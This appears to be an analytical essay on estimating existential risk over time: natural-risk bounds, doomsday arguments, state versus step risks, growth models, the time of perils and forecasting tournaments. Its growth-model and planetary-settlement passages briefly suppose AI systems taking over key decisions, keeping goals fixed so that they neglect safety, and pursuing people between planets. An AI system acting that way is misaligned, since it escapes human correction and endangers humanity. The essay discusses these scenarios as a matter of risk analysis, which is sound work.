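| Gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | 1 in 1.7 million |

These long-run averages overstate the coming century's risk from asteroids more than a kilometre across because, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh, astronomers have now worked out the paths of 95% of them.

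One estimate is that eruptions of this size happen about once every 17,000 years. That rate is about five times the "likely" bound. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that it also exceeds their most conservative bound, but it is slightly lower than that bound, which is 1 in 14,000. If these eruptions usually caused human extinction, humans would have been very lucky to survive a dozen or so of them.

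The worst eruption of the past two million years was Toba, in Indonesia, 74,000 years ago. Some researchers once thought it had nearly wiped out humanity, but the evidence suggests otherwise. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most species of great ape show no collapse in numbers at the time. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that volcanologists doubt any single eruption could cause human extinction, which also weakens the suspicion that humanity survived Toba only by luck.

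Without those eruptions and the smaller asteroids, the events in the table have a combined frequency of about 1 in 4.7 million a year. Even if every such event killed everyone, the extinction rate from them would be less than a fifth of the tightest bound. Mass extinctions are rarer still. The fossil record contains 18 in the past 541 million years, counting the lesser ones, or about one every 30 million years. There is no comparable frequency for an extinction-level disease.

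### Whether the ancestral rate still applies

An upper bound based on how long humans have survived applies to today's natural risk only if that risk has stayed constant or fallen. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say so, and they exclude climate change, nuclear weapons and other human-made threats. The survival record also constrains only the average rate over the whole period. If the natural rate had risen to 1 in 1,000 a year for just the last thousand years, humans would still have had a 37% chance of surviving those years, so 200,000 years of survival can't rule out such a rise.

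Some natural risks have probably fallen, because people now live on every continent, store food and can track asteroids. But civilization also has weaknesses that hunter-gatherers didn't. The risk researcher Seth Baum, cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh, argues that the 1 in 870,000 bound doesn't account for how ancient threats interact with these weaknesses. Baum has also proposed treating asteroids as small as 100 metres across as potential causes of global catastrophe. For most of human history, an impact that size would have been a local disaster. Today a government might mistake one for a nuclear attack and retaliate, a possibility that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues themselves raise.

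Disease is the most serious case in which this estimate may not apply. When people lived in small, scattered groups, a pathogen that killed everyone it reached might have wiped out one group and spread no further. The survival of the species is therefore weak evidence of what the same pathogen would do among eight billion people linked by air travel. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make this point, citing David Manheim, who has questioned low estimates of natural pandemic risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh illustrates the danger of contact between populations with the epidemics that European colonists brought to the Americas, which killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population.

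Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* reports a study that put the chance of a pandemic on the scale of the 1918 influenza at between 0.3% and 1.9% a year. At a constant rate, that is 26% to 85% per century. But the 1918 outbreak killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, and ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work describing how a natural pandemic could cause extinction by itself.

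It is also unclear whether travel makes the worst-case pandemic worse. Freethink's *Air travel could be stopping the next plague* describes a University of Oxford model in which frequent contact spreads milder strains, and the resulting immunity protects people against deadlier ones.

Even when conditions have changed, the bound shows how much the change must have raised the risk for a given estimate to be right. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction from natural disease at 1 in 1,000 a year. Under Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' bounds, modern conditions must then have multiplied the ancestral risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 under the tightest of them. Nearly all of the claimed risk would come from modern conditions, and the person making the claim should be able to say what those conditions are.

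The bound also covers only extinction, not a permanent collapse of civilization. Civilization in any form is only about 10,000 years old. Applied to that period, the same formula gives a "likely" bound of 1 in 4,300 a year, or 2.3% a century, which is twenty times weaker than the bound on extinction. For industrial civilization, which is about 250 years old, the bound is about 60% a century, too high to rule out much. The figure of 1 in 870,000 is therefore not a bound on natural *existential* risk, which includes permanent collapse as well as extinction.

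Even with these limits, the bound supports the paper's conclusion that human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones. If President Kennedy was right about the odds of nuclear war in 1962, and one such war in a thousand would end in extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times the most conservative bound on the natural rate. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, which models the survival of civilizations under nuclear threat, gives hazard rates of 0.1% to 1% a year.

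### Gott's argument from elapsed time

Some writers have tried to infer the total extinction rate, including human-made risks, from humanity's position in its own history. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the best-known version in *Nature* in 1993. In *A grim reckoning* (Gott 1997), he traces the idea to a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old. He assumed that the timing of his visit was not special, which gave him a 50% chance of having arrived in the middle half of the wall's life. In that case, the wall would last for another 2⅔ to 24 years, between a third and three times its age. It came down 20 years later, within that range.

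At 95% confidence, the range for the remaining lifetime widens to between 1/39 and 39 times the present age. For humans, a species 200,000 years old, that is between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. In general, the probability that something lasts for at least another Y times its present age is 1/(1 + Y).

Gott presents the result as a reason to colonize space quickly, but it implies only a small near-term risk. For the next hundred years, Y is 100/200,000, so the chance of extinction is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. The implied hazard rate also falls with each year humanity survives, because the rule bases its prediction on how long humanity has already lasted. The rule gives humanity a 50% chance of surviving another 200,000 years, whereas a constant rate with the same starting value would give 37%.

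The physicist Carlton Caves makes the main objection in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). He accepts that if you come upon something at a random moment, without knowing its age, there is a 50% chance that it is in the first half of its life. But once you know its age, the prediction depends on how long such things usually last, which is why a 60-year-old does not have a 50% chance of reaching 120.

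In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. For each of the six that were over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 at two-to-one odds that it would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, saying that his rule applied to a dog chosen at random from the whole list. All six dogs had died by 2008, before any reached twice its 1999 age.

The same distinction explains an apparent success of Gott's method. *Space Longevity* reports that his 95% range was right for 94.55% of the 313 world leaders in power on one day in 1993. A group of leaders chosen without regard to how long they have served should produce roughly that result, whatever the usual length of a term. The result doesn't show that the range is right for a leader known to have been in office for thirty years.

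Caves also identifies when the rule holds for a known age. If Π(T) is the prior probability that something lasts at least T, the chance that it lasts at least another Yt once it has reached age t is Π((1 + Y)t)/Π(t). This equals 1/(1 + Y) for every age only if Π(T) is proportional to 1/T, so that the prior density falls as 1/T². Such a prior has no typical lifespan. Caves concedes that the rule is the best available when no time scale is known.

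Gott thinks humanity's age is the only evidence we have for how long it will last, because there are no data on other intelligent species. But data on mammals and early humans give a timescale of around a million years for natural extinction. For nuclear weapons, the relevant timescales depend more on politics and technology than on the age of the species.

### Simpson's argument from births

Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, defends the Doomsday Argument, which holds that a person alive today has no reason to think they were born especially early among all the humans who will ever live. If r is the number of people born so far, about 100 billion, then on Simpson's analysis the probability that at least B more will be born is r/(r + B), the same rule as Gott's with births in place of years.

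At the present rate of 140 million births a year, another 100 billion births would take about 700 years, so humanity has even odds of lasting that long. Simpson gives the risk of extinction as 0.2% a year and 13% by the end of this century. The annual figure is rounded up from 0.17%, which is equivalent to 13% over the 84 years from 2016 to 2100 and is also what his formula gives after allowing for uncertainty about r.

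The rule gives a 0.05% chance of extinction over the next hundred years when applied to years and about 12% when applied to births, roughly 250 times as much. The estimates differ because a century is only 0.05% of the time humans have existed, but at current birth rates it adds 14% to the number who have ever lived. Gott gives a reason to count births in his own article, where he argues that people should expect to find themselves in a crowded century because most people are born in one.

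Critics of the Doomsday Argument most often reply that a person is more likely to exist if more people ever exist. A future with a hundred times as many people then gets a hundred times the weight, which cancels the improbability of being born so early in it. Simpson grants the premise but says the extra people could equally well be spread over many small civilizations. He compares civilizations to urns of numbered balls. If a million balls are divided among urns of equal size and someone draws a ball numbered 20, there were probably many urns with just over 20 balls each, because a few huge urns would contain very few 20s.

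This answers the critics only if we know nothing else about humanity. Simpson's probability for a civilization's total population N falls as 1/N², the same form as the prior that Caves showed Gott's rule requires. The result doesn't depend on one parameter of Simpson's model, which he regards as a sign that it applies broadly. But the 1/N² form comes largely from his assumption that he knows nothing about the typical size of civilizations, so anyone with real information about humanity's prospects should expect a different answer.

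Lampton (2020), in *Doomsday*, objects to the comparison between space and time on which the argument rests. Simpson had asked why someone's position in space should be typical of humanity but not their position in time. Lampton replies that the full distribution of people across latitudes is known, so he can work out that his home in California is at about the 60th percentile, but nobody knows the future part of the distribution over time. He concludes that early and late extinction remain equally likely given only that about 100 billion people have lived so far.

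Statisticians often estimate an unknown total from a sample, so not knowing how many people will ever live doesn't defeat the argument by itself. The disagreement is over what the evidence is. If the evidence is that 100 billion people have been born, it doesn't favour any longer future over another, because all of them include those births. If it is that a randomly chosen person was the 100 billionth, that result is more probable the shorter the future is. Simpson's argument depends on the second reading, but nobody drew today's people at random from everyone who will ever live.

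Even if one accepts the argument, the annual figure needs care, because the argument gives a risk per birth, of about 1 in 100 billion. The annual risk it implies would halve if the number of births per year halved, but would stay the same if every nuclear weapon were dismantled.

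## Deciding whether the rate is constant over time

A probability of catastrophe over a century converts to a meaningful yearly rate only if the risk builds up over time. One test is whether the risk would grow in proportion if the dangerous situation lasted twice as long but was otherwise the same. If countries kept their nuclear arsenals for two centuries instead of one, the risk of a nuclear war would roughly double, so a yearly rate makes sense. But some dangers come from going through a change once, such as the arrival of AI systems more capable than people. Taking twice as long over that change wouldn't necessarily double the risk and might reduce it.

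### State risks and step risks

A *state risk* builds up for as long as a situation lasts. A *step risk*, or transition risk, comes from going through a single transition and mostly doesn't depend on how long the transition takes. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), though a few mentions are older.

The same entry illustrates state risk with an asteroid strike, which is more likely to have happened by 2030 than by 2029. But this is also true of a step risk whose date is unknown, because the transition could happen in the extra year. Distinguishing state risks from step risks requires assuming that the transition happens and varying only how long it takes.

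Suppose someone thinks the transition to highly capable AI carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, with no risk from AI before or after it. Spread over a century, that is about 0.1% a year. But if the transition happens within the next ten years, the risk for that decade is 10%, while a rate of 0.1% a year implies only 1%. After the transition the remaining risk is zero, but the constant rate continues to add risk, for a cumulative 19% after two centuries and 65% after ten. A constant rate also implies that completing the transition in half the time would halve the risk, which is close to the opposite of what most people worried about AI believe.

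A step risk can have a yearly rate while its date is uncertain, which is the chance that the transition happens that year multiplied by the risk it carries. If the transition is certain to happen within the next twenty years and is equally likely in each, a 10% step risk adds about 0.5 percentage points a year for twenty years and nothing afterwards. The figure of 0.1% a year is right only for someone who thinks the transition is certain to happen this century and equally likely in each year, and even then it can't be extended into the next century. It is clearer to give the size of the step and a forecast of its date separately.

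Some hazards combine a step risk with a state risk. Growiec and Prettner contrast their work with earlier economic models that treat advanced AI as a one-off gamble. In some of their scenarios, humanity survives the moment when AI takes over the main decisions, and the danger then builds up for decades. An estimate of "AI risk" that includes those scenarios covers both the step risk at that moment and the state risk afterward, and only the state risk has a rate that can continue indefinitely.

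The EA Forum entry argues that natural risks tend to be state risks and human-made ones step risks, so most existential risk probably comes from transitions. This argument seems hasty, because nuclear arsenals are human-made and the danger from them lasts as long as they do. The conclusion may still be right for someone who, like Ord, attributes most of the total risk to AI, but it depends on that attribution.

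State risks and transition risks can favor different timing. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* (Sandberg, 2017) represents a state risk as the slope of a survival curve and a transition risk as a vertical drop. If the transition leaves the slope unchanged and the drop is the same size whenever it comes, its timing doesn't affect the chance of surviving to a given later date. If the transition makes the slope gentler, an earlier drop is better, as long as it is no larger than a later one would be.

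Suppose other hazards carry a risk of 0.1% a year until the transition and 0.01% a year afterwards, and the transition itself adds a step risk of 10%. If it happens in year 10, the risk over the century is 11.7%. If it happens in year 60, the risk is 15.6%, because humanity spends fifty more years exposed to the higher rate. The delay would leave the century's risk unchanged if people used those fifty years to cut the step risk from 10% to about 5.9%. Bostrom thinks the state risks of the world before advanced AI are low compared with the step risk from AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, from a reading group on his book, this is a big part of why he regards fast progress in computer hardware as mostly undesirable.

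### Four shapes of hazard

A hazard rate can stay constant over time, rise, peak and then subside, or fall steadily. The table gives one example of each, all with a 1 in 6 risk in the first century. That risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard (the yearly rate added up over the hundred years) of 0.182.

| Shape | Rule after the first century | Survival after 2 centuries | After 10 centuries | For ever |
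|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 in 6 every century | 69% | 16% | 0 |
| Rising | Hazard grows by 0.182 each century | 58% | 0.004% | 0 |
| Temporary peak | 1 in 6 once more, then 0.1% a century | 69% | 69% | 0 |
| Falling | Hazard halves each century | 76% | 69% | 69% |

A risk of 1 in 6 this century is compatible with every row of the table, but the chance of surviving a thousand years ranges from better than two in three to about 1 in 23,000. Any extension of a one-century estimate therefore depends mostly on how the rate is assumed to change over time.

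### The condition for surviving indefinitely

The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X), where X is the sum of all future hazard:

X = ∫ h(t) dt, integrated from 0 to infinity

If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain sooner or later. If X is finite, humanity has some chance of surviving for ever.

If the risk is 1 in 6 every century, the hazard is 0.182 per century and the total grows without limit. The chance of surviving ten centuries is (5/6)^10, or 16%, and the chance of surviving fifty is about 1 in 9,000. If the hazard instead starts at 0.182 and halves each century, all the later centuries together add only as much hazard as the first. The total, 0.182 + 0.091 + 0.046 + …, then never exceeds 0.365, and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−0.365), or 69%.

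A falling rate doesn't by itself give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely. Suppose the hazard in the second century is half that of the first, in the third a third, and in the fourth a quarter. The sum of these hazards grows very slowly but without limit. Humanity would have a 59% chance of lasting ten centuries, 26% of lasting a thousand centuries and 7% of lasting a million, but no chance of lasting forever. If the hazard instead fell with the square of the century's number (a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth), the sum would be finite and humanity would have a 74% chance of surviving indefinitely. Under Gott's rule the hazard falls in the first, slower way, so eventual extinction is certain even though the average waiting time is infinite.

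Any permanent minimum rate, however small, also makes the sum infinite, which is why the temporary peak has a zero in the table. But a minimum of one in a million per century would still leave humanity an average of 100 million years, so failing the strict condition may not matter much. For most purposes it is more useful to ask how soon and how far the rate falls.

### Models in which the hazard rises

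Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, builds the hazard up from people. If E actors each have the means to end civilization, and each has a probability P of using it in a given year, the chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(Ey). The yearly hazard is then roughly E × P, and the median survival time is about 0.7 divided by that product. (Sotos's endpoint is the loss of the ability to communicate across interstellar space, which is broader than extinction.)

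For nuclear weapons he sets E at about two, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For the median survival time to be at least 1,000 years, each leader can have no more than a 0.035% chance a year of starting the final war. Biotechnology could make E far larger. If 10,000 people had the capability and each had a 1 in 10 million chance a year of using it, the hazard would be 0.1% a year. The median would then be about 700 years, with a 1% chance of the end within ten years. A million people at 1 in a billion each would give the same result.

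The rate is constant if E and P are fixed, but it rises as the technology spreads. If E, the number of capable actors, grows by a fraction r each year, a median of y years under the constant model falls to ln(1 + ry)/r. For example, a median of 600 years falls to about 195 if E grows by 1% a year, and to about 130 if it grows by 2%. Sotos warns that the growth model becomes nonsensical over long periods, because nothing grows exponentially forever.

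The formula is hard to fault, but its inputs are close to guesses. To gauge how large E might become, Sotos counted authors in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and found about 180,000 names on five or more articles about genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. Making and releasing a pathogen that ends civilization takes far more than the ability to publish on genetics, and he acknowledges that far fewer people engineer organisms. Nobody has measured P. Sotos also counts actors only if they can overcome existing defences, so better vaccines or detection could make E fall even as knowledge spreads. Still, the model shows that anyone who believes in a constant rate must assume that, for weapons of this type, either the number of people who could use them stops growing or each person's chance of doing so falls as fast as that number rises.

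Growiec and Prettner get a rising hazard from economic output. They imagine an economy run by AI in which side effects of growth, such as pollution, new weapons or people's loss of agency, make extinction steadily more likely. In one version the yearly hazard is ε × log C, where C is consumption as a multiple of subsistence and ε is the strength of the link. Consumption that grows exponentially then makes the hazard climb in a straight line. If consumption starts at subsistence and grows at rate g, humanity lasts on average

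√(π / (2εg)) years.

With ε at 0.001 and growth of 5% a year, the expected time to catastrophe is 177 years. At 30% growth, which the paper treats as plausible after full automation, it is 72 years. The hazard in the second case rises from 0.03% a year after the first year to 3% a year after a century, so an annual rate estimated early on would badly understate the later risk. In the paper's other version, the hazard rises with consumption and then levels off, so a constant rate eventually becomes a fair description.

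Both formulas are assumptions chosen for illustration, and Growiec and Prettner call them conservative because an earlier model made the hazard grow faster with consumption. The more important assumption is that nobody responds to the growing hazard. The hazard rises in their model because the AI's goals became fixed before anyone recognized the danger, so the AI spends nothing on safety. If the AI could still correct its goals, they would expect it to start spending on safety, and the hazard would eventually fall.

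### Growth, safety spending and a hazard that peaks

The idea that the hazard comes down comes from Aschenbrenner, in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a model he circulated in draft in 2020. An economy divides its workers and researchers between ordinary consumption and safety. The hazard rate is

h = k × C^ε / H^β

where C is consumption, H is the output of the safety sector, ε and β measure how strongly each affects the hazard, and k is a constant. Early on, people are poor enough that extra consumption is worth some extra danger. As they get richer, another unit of consumption adds less to their welfare, while the life they would lose in a catastrophe becomes more valuable. They move more resources into safety, and the hazard traces an upside-down U. Economists call this a Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that some of them have found between income and pollution.

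Such a curve can satisfy the condition for indefinite survival. For example, if ε and β are both 1, consumption grows by 1% a year and safety output grows by 2%, the hazard falls by about 1% a year. If it starts at 0.182% a year, the total future hazard is 0.182% ÷ 1%, or 0.182. This corresponds to a 1 in 6 risk for the whole future, the same as Ord's figure for a single century. But the result depends on the exponents. Aschenbrenner concedes that if larger economies are much more dangerous and the returns to research diminish quickly, it may be impossible to avert an eventual catastrophe.

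The model also implies that faster growth raises the annual risk at first but brings forward the time when people are rich enough to pay for safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes this trade-off between higher annual risk and fewer years of exposure.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, add the simpler reason that acceleration reduces the time spent at each level of technology. Suppose a set of technologies brings a hazard of 0.3% a year until better ones replace it. If that takes a century, the risk is 26%. If progress is twice as fast, it takes fifty years and the risk is 14%. In the December 2025 version, they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high. As Growiec and Prettner describe this version, society lowers the hazard by giving up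 part of its potential consumption, and avoids extinction only if the share it still consumes shrinks towards zero fast enough.

The argument for speed assumes that standing still is dangerous, so it is strongest for state risks, such as those in a world that already has nuclear weapons. If a technology's danger lies in its first use, reaching it sooner doesn't reduce that danger, and having less time to test it might increase it. The argument may therefore hold for nuclear arsenals but not for AI. It also doesn't establish that the next level of technology is safer than the present one.

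### The time of perils

The *time of perils* hypothesis is that existential risk is high now and will soon fall to a permanently low level. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilizations on many planets acquiring the power to destroy themselves. Some survive by setting limits on what they may do, and the others perish.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, assumes a high risk r in each of N perilous centuries and a much lower risk in every century after that. The chance of surviving the perilous centuries is (1 − r)^N. At 20% a century, that is 64% for two centuries, 33% for five, 11% for ten and 1% for twenty. The later rate matters just as much, since a risk of 1% a century would give the survivors only about 10,000 more years on average. The hypothesis therefore requires a short perilous period followed by a very large drop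 in risk. Thorstad focuses on what this implies for the value of reducing risk, which is a separate question from whether the drop is likely.

One reason to expect the risk to fall is that it must have risen recently. Humanity's long survival rules out a 1 in 6 risk per century through most of its past, so anyone who accepts Ord's estimate already believes the risk rose sharply, and a later fall may not be much stranger. Thorstad starts from the claim that new technology caused the rise. Future technology will probably be far more powerful, which suggests the rate will stay high or keep climbing. Those who expect it to fall need to explain how people will bring the danger under control, and Thorstad examines three explanations.

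The first is that humanity will grow wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who has yet to acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad objects that nobody has explained how these virtues would arise or how much risk they would remove. On unity, he argues that many countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so a world government would have at most twenty times as many people to consider, and at most twenty times the motive to prevent extinction. Only India and China are that large, and the multiplier would be about 24 for the United States and more than 100 for Britain. Even these multipliers are well short of the 2,000-fold drop in risk from 20% to 0.01% a century.

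But a motive twenty times stronger does not necessarily make the risk twenty times lower. Funding one decisive measure might nearly eliminate a hazard, while large sums spent on the wrong measures might achieve nothing. Thorstad's calculation shows that the argument from wisdom is incomplete, but it does not establish how far the risk could fall.

Thorstad thinks the Kuznets curve is probably the best argument for the hypothesis, but he has several objections. In Aschenbrenner's original model, consumption drives the risk, whereas the people most worried about extinction blame technologies such as AI and synthetic biology. Safety research can also be dangerous. Ord, for example, opposes developing ways to deflect asteroids, since someone could use them to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. Finally, the curve appears when society allocates its resources optimally, but in practice each country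 would prefer others to pay for a benefit that everyone shares, and politicians facing elections neglect the distant future.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later argument about time spent at each level of technology partly answers the first objection, because it doesn't assume that consumption causes the danger. The objection about optimal spending is harder to answer. A society that underspends may still spend more as it grows richer, so risk could still rise and then fall, with a higher and later peak, but the theory doesn't determine how much later. At a risk of 20% a century, a delay of three centuries would about halve humanity's chance of reaching the safe period.

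The third explanation is that people will settle other planets, so no single disaster can reach everyone. Thorstad replies that this mainly helps with natural hazards, which Ord puts at only 1 in 10,000 for the century. How much it would help with engineered pathogens or hostile AI depends on whether catastrophes on different planets are independent. Sotos treats each planet as a separate civilization, because one attack would not necessarily kill people on all of them. With five planets and an independent 1 in 6 risk on each, the chance of losing all five in the same century is about 1 in 7,800. If an AI system could pursue people between planets, the risks would not be independent and this calculation would be invalid. Sotos also expects dangerous biotechnology to arrive well before any large-scale settlement, in which case settlement would come too late to shorten the most dangerous period.

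Thorstad leaves aside a fourth possibility, that advanced AI ends the time of perils, perhaps by putting one capable authority in charge of managing every other risk. He says the questions this raises are too difficult to settle in one paper. That is a reasonable limit, but it excludes the route that some of his opponents consider most likely.

AI also supports a weaker form of the hypothesis, one that doesn't require humanity to grow wiser or richer. If the whole of Ord's 1 in 10 for AI is a step risk, it disappears after the transition. His 1 in 6 total then leaves about 7% a century from everything else, if the other risks are independent and stay as they are. That is less than half the original rate, but humanity would still have only a 46% chance of lasting another ten centuries.

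### Reading a shape from forecasts at several dates

Probabilities from the same people for several dates can show how the rate they expect changes over time, which a single probability can't. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants for the probability of extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

Its 169 participants were experts in fields relevant to existential risk and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. An account by the institute and Rose Hadshar lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but these numbers are apparently reversed, since the results it reports include 88 superforecasters. Participants discussed their forecasts in teams and revised them over four stages. They also wrote out their reasons, and the organizers gave prizes for good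 ones.

Nobody can pay forecasters for accuracy about 2100 soon enough to motivate them. For dates after 2030, the organizers instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other superforecasters and experts will say. This encourages careful thought about the arguments but could also reward knowing one's colleagues. Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored better mainly because they were better at predicting each other, and that they are a fairly small social group.

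The question on AI was about the probability that AI would cause extinction or reduce the world's population below 5,000. The table gives the median answers and the average yearly rates they imply, counting eight years from the tournament to 2030.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| By 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| By 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Yearly rate to 2030 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 40,000 |
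| Yearly rate, 2030 to 2050 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 1,800 |
| Yearly rate, 2050 to 2100 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 2,600 |

The superforecasters' yearly rate rises about 560-fold between the first period and the last. Someone who had only their figure for 2100 and assumed a constant rate would get about 1 in 20,000 a year. That is nearly 400 times their rate for the years to 2030 and about a third below their rate for the years after 2050.

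The experts' rate rises about twentyfold and then falls by just under 30%, so their answers look more like a temporary peak. The fall is weak evidence, though, because only 29 experts answered and each median comes from a separate question. The person who gave the median answer for 2050 may not be the one who gave it for 2100, so the curve might not match any individual's view. These problems are unlikely to explain the superforecasters' rise, because it is so large.

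Both curves probably reflect beliefs about when AI would become powerful enough to be dangerous, as well as how dangerous it would be. The main arguments that teams recorded included disagreement over whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. A step risk with an uncertain date, probably decades away, would produce this pattern of very little risk at first and much more later.

These forecasts are more than four years old, and AI has progressed much faster than the forecasters expected. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares some of the short-term forecasts with what happened. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three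 tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%. By April 2026, according to Growiec and Prettner, the median Metaculus forecast for when AI would be able to do all economically valuable work was 2032.

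The timing of the tournament's curves is therefore out of date, especially for the first period. If AI reaches by 2030 the level that superforecasters expected in 2050, and they were right about the danger at each level, then the 0.03% risk they estimated by 2050 applies by 2030 instead. That is 300 times their original 2030 estimate. Their 2100 estimate would also rise, because more of the dangerous period would fall before 2100.

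The superforecasters' mistakes about the speed of AI are a good reason to move their curve earlier, but weaker evidence about how high it should go, because the danger at each level is a separate question. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

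## Extrapolating a forecast when the rate itself is uncertain

Even if the true annual rate of nuclear war never changes, a 1% chance next year implies a 63% chance over the century only if the forecaster is certain that the rate is 1%. Most people who give a 1% estimate are probably averaging over several rates they think possible, and would lower that estimate after fifty years of peace.

### Two possible rates

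Suppose the true rate is permanently either zero or 2% a year, and a forecaster thinks the two equally likely. Her forecast for next year is the average, 1%. To find the risk over a century, imagine 1,000 worlds, 500 with each rate. All 500 safe worlds survive, but only 0.98^100, or 13%, of the dangerous ones do, which is about 66. So about 566 worlds survive, and the risk is 43%.

Only 12% of the surviving worlds are dangerous. Someone in a surviving world who knows only that there was no war should therefore expect a rate of 12% of 2%, or about 0.23% a year. The risk for the second century is 10%. The expected rate has fallen because most of the dangerous worlds did not survive, though no world has become safer.

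Multiplying each year's chance of survival still gives the right answer, as long as each year's estimate takes into account that peace has lasted until then. In this example, the estimated annual risk falls to about 0.5% by year 50, so it is a mistake to use the first year's 1% for all hundred years.

Uncertainty about the rate raises the estimated chance of long-run survival because lowering the rate changes that chance more than raising it by the same amount. Cutting a known rate from 1% to zero raises the chance of surviving a century from 37% to 100%, a gain of 63 percentage points, while raising the rate to 2% lowers it by only 23 points. For any spread of rates and any period longer than a year, averaging survival over the possible rates gives a higher chance than using the average rate. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, since survival is a convex function of the rate. The difference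 is small over short periods. The ten-year risk, for example, is 9.1% in the two-rate example and 9.6% at a known 1%.

Uncertainty about the annual rate lowers the century's risk only if it is uncertainty about the long-run level. If the rate were set at random each year, at zero or 2% with equal probability, a quiet year would be no evidence about the next one, and the century's risk would be 63%, the same as at a constant 1% rate. Ups and downs in international tension therefore don't lower the total by themselves.

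### The gamma mixture

Few people believe in exactly two possible rates. A more flexible choice is the gamma distribution, which spreads belief over all positive rates using two parameters, a shape a and a number of years b. The average rate is a/b, and the standard deviation is that average divided by √a, so a small a means a wide spread. Weighting the survival probability e^(−ht) at each rate h by the gamma density, and adding up over all rates, gives a simple result:

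S(t) = (b / (b + t))^a

*The Lindy Effect* (Dorsch, 2026) gives the updating rule behind the effect. After t years without the event, belief about the rate is still a gamma distribution with the same a, but b becomes b + t. The expected rate therefore falls from a/b to a/(b + t). One can think of b as the number of years without the event already built into the forecast, and each new one increases b by 1.

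All the beliefs in this table give an expected rate of 1% a year at the start:

| Belief about the rate | Risk over 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Expected rate after 100 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1% | 63% | 0.005% | 1% |
| Gamma, a = 10 | 61% | 0.1% | 0.91% |
| Gamma, a = 3 | 58% | 1.2% | 0.75% |
| Gamma, a = 1 | 50% | 9% | 0.5% |
| Gamma, a = 0.5 | 42% | 22% | 0.33% |
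| Zero or 2%, equally likely | 43% | 50% | 0.23% |

A shape of 1 puts 90% of the belief between about 0.05% and 3% a year, which is probably no wider than many nuclear forecasters' real uncertainty. It lowers the century's risk modestly, from 63% to 50%, but makes surviving a thousand years about 2,000 times more likely. The average and standard deviation of the rate aren't enough to determine the long-run results. Both are the same in the a = 1 row and the last row, but the long-run results differ because the last row puts half the belief on a rate of exactly zero.

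The correction is larger when the starting rate is high. At a known 5% a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for a century is 0.6%. With the same starting rate and a shape of 1, it is 17%, and forty years without nuclear war would lower the annual forecast to 1.7%. A more realistic starting rate of 1.4% gives a 76% chance of nuclear war within the century if the rate is known and constant, and 57% with a shape of about 0.9.

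### Annual estimates of nuclear war

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Martin Hellman of Stanford University treats each year since 1955 as a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. A run of tails is weak evidence about the chance of heads, so he also looks at near misses. In 1962, for example, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo, and another officer talked him out of it. Hellman thinks around 25% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the crew would have used it, since one of the two officers wanted to. Two officers are a very small sample, and converting near misses like this into an annual rate requires several such guesses.

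Hellman makes a simpler case for 1% a year in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*. He rules out 10% because the chance of getting through sixty years without a nuclear war would have been less than 1 in 500. He rules out 0.1% because it would mean current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a war. That leaves 1% as the nearest power of ten, with a range of roughly 0.3% to 3%.

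The argument against 10% is strong, but the one against 0.1% only restates the rate as a waiting time and relies on readers finding it implausible, as Hellman says most of the roughly 1,000 people he has informally polled do. The record can't rule out 0.1%, because sixty years of peace would be 94% likely at that rate and 55% likely at 1%. Anyone less confident than Hellman that the low rates are wrong has a spread of possible rates that makes a century of peace more likely.

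Hellman estimates that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably carried more than 10% of all the risk since 1955, but he uses a constant rate for the future because nobody can tell when the next such crisis will come. This is a fair reason to spread the risk evenly over future years, but it doesn't justify certainty about its level. In a 2021 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he accepts that nobody can tell a risk of 1% a year from one of 2%. Over a century, those rates give cumulative probabilities of 63% and 87%.

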